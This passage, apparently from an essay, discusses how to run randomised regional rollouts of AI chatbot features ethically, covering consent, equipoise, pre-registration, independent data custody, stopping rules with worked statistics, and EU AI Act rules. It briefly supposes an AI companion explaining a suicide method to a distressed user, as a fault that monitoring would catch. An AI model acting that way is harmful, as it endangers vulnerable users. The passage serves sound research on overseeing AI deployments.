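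No official can consent on behalf of a region's residents. Weijer and colleagues argue that proxy consent is for people who can't decide for themselves, and that the proxy must know their values. An official with legitimate authority can only permit the region to take part. Researchers interviewed for *Researchers' perceptions of ethical challenges in cluster randomized trials* had trouble finding anyone with that authority over a municipality or social group. A health minister could plausibly release hospital records, but few residents would accept that the minister can enrol them in a chatbot trial.

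Officials also have their own interests. Goldstein and colleagues cite a concern that health administrators may block research that could expose weaknesses in their services. Asking all eight regions for consent before the draw makes sense, so that fewer drop out later.

### Objections from both groups of regions

People in the treated regions can object that the company is exposing them to a harm it suspects, and people in the control regions can object that they are missing out on something useful. Random assignment is justified when experts are genuinely uncertain which group is right, a condition that medical ethicists call equipoise.

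According to Weijer and colleagues, people in a control group must not lose effective care that they would have had without the trial, even if they are promised it later. So if a company has a filter that is known to prevent suicides and would otherwise launch it everywhere, it can't withhold the filter from four regions for a study. Launching in waves doesn't solve this, because some people still wait for research purposes.

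The best reply to both objections is that companies already release features unevenly, as OpenAI did with dots and ChatGPT Health, without measuring the consequences. If a company will stagger a launch anyway, randomising the order lets it learn about the effects without exposing more people. But this doesn't justify delaying the launch longer than planned, or releasing something the company believes is dangerous. The study also needs a reasonable chance of detecting a harm that people worry about, since otherwise the knowledge gained can't justify the risk.

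Ethicists disagree about how much of a randomised rollout an ethics committee should review. Goldstein and colleagues describe a debate on government health programmes in which one side argues that a committee should review only what the researchers do, such as collecting data, because the programme would go ahead with or without them. Charles Weijer and Monica Taljaard reply that a government that lets researchers randomise provinces is not running its programme as usual. Their reply seems right for an AI rollout too, because random assignment decides which regions get the feature a year early.

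### Registration and custody of the data

Drawing lots prevents a company from choosing favourable regions, but the company could still choose a favourable outcome measure afterwards. Researchers should therefore publish the main outcome measure, the list of acceptable allocations, the code for drawing one, the analysis code and the stopping rule before the launch. They can prove that nobody repeated the draw to get a preferred result by announcing beforehand that the numbers from a future public lottery will determine it. Researchers can build on existing medical checklists. *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* (2025) covers the protocol, and *CONSORT 2025 statement* has 30 items for the final report, including a new section on open science.

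Independent analysts, not the company, should hold the outcome data. Health departments can send them hospital records directly, while the company supplies only the number of users in each region. The Australian cardiac trial has a similar arrangement, with national and state units overseeing the linking of patients' records. If managers could see emergencies rising in the treated regions, they might quietly tone down the feature there, and the study would no longer measure the version they planned to launch. They should still fix a dangerous feature, but they should do so openly and under the stopping rule.

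### When to stop

Most large medical trials have an independent committee that reviews the results while the trial is running. It requires stronger evidence than usual to stop the trial early, because early results can fluctuate by chance. In *Interim data monitoring in cluster randomised trials*, Hemming, Martin and colleagues (2021) describe a common rule that requires a p-value below 0.001 and apply it to a trial with 80 health facilities, though they note that nobody has validated the rule for cluster trials. A committee may accept weaker evidence of harm. The threshold for harm was 0.01 in a trial of individual patients with lung failure, described in *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*.

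With eight regions, a two-sided randomisation test can't produce a p-value below 0.029, or 0.125 if the regions are matched in pairs, so it could never meet either threshold. Reaching 0.001 takes at least 14 regions if any half of them can be assigned the feature, and at least 22 if they are matched in pairs.

A t-test can reach a p-value of 0.001, but only if the harm is very large. In the earlier example, with 2,200 emergencies a year in each group and a drift of 5%, the standard error halfway through the year is about 5.5%. With eight regions, a p-value of 0.001 requires an estimated increase of six times the standard error, or 33%. That is about 360 emergencies in the treated regions beyond the 1,100 expected. With a 20-point adoption gap, users' risk would have to rise by more than 160% to produce that increase.

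The committee could instead use past records to set a trigger in advance, such as a pause if the estimated rise in self-harm at six months exceeds 15%. If those records give the right standard error, the trigger would pause about one harmless feature in 300. If a feature doubled its users' risk, and so raised self-harm across the region by 20%, the trigger would catch it about four times in five. Checking every month would catch large harms sooner but cause more false alarms.

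Delayed records make early stopping even harder if the main outcome is deaths rather than emergency visits. In *The EPICS Trial*, a study of child survival in Guinea-Bissau, the committee expected to first see results about a year and a half after randomisation, because the outcome was one-year survival. On that schedule, a one-year rollout would end before the committee had any results that could justify stopping it.

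Reports of individual cases can arrive much faster. *The Fear Reduction Exercised Early (FREE) approach to low back pain*, a protocol for a trial that randomised doctors, rules out interim analyses, partly because cluster trials are unsuited to them. But patients and doctors are asked to report possible harms continuously, and an independent committee reviews the reports.

For the companion feature, the committee would need to read conversations as well as count deaths. If a fifth of the people in four regions of two million people each use the feature, about 220 users a year will die by suicide at the average American rate, even if the feature is harmless. A user's death is therefore weak evidence on its own that the feature is dangerous. The committee should be able to halt the feature over a single transcript in which the companion explains a suicide method to a distressed user, because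 that is strong evidence of a dangerous fault. Regional statistics would not reveal the fault, because even three deaths caused by it in a year would add only 0.3% to the 1,100 suicides expected there.

Case reports can't replace the regional comparison, because they may never include the people whom the AI companion talked out of suicide. A feature that the company pauses after three terrible transcripts could still have prevented more deaths than it caused. But the company can fix the fault during the pause and then resume.

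The stopping rule should also specify how the company will withdraw the feature. Switching it off overnight could cause self-harm among users who have become attached to it, so the company might first close it to new users and then give existing ones notice and support. Researchers should keep counting emergencies throughout and report the period after the halt separately. In the trial that Hemming and colleagues describe, the monitoring committee advises a separate independent committee, which decides whether to stop. A company would need to commit by contract to obey such a decision, unless a regulator could enforce it.

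### What the EU's AI Act allows

Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows companies to test certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions. They need a plan that states, among other things, where the test will take place, on whom and for how long. The plan could presumably include a random draw between regions. Article 60 also lets national authorities demand information and inspect tests without warning, but it doesn't oblige any company to run a test.

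Article 61 of the EU AI Act, which was due to apply from August 2, 2026, requires informed consent from participants before a test begins. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the company to delete their personal data.

These rules cover areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024). A companion feature doesn't obviously belong to any of these areas. An AI system that assesses pupils might fall under education, and researchers could then compare exam results between regions.
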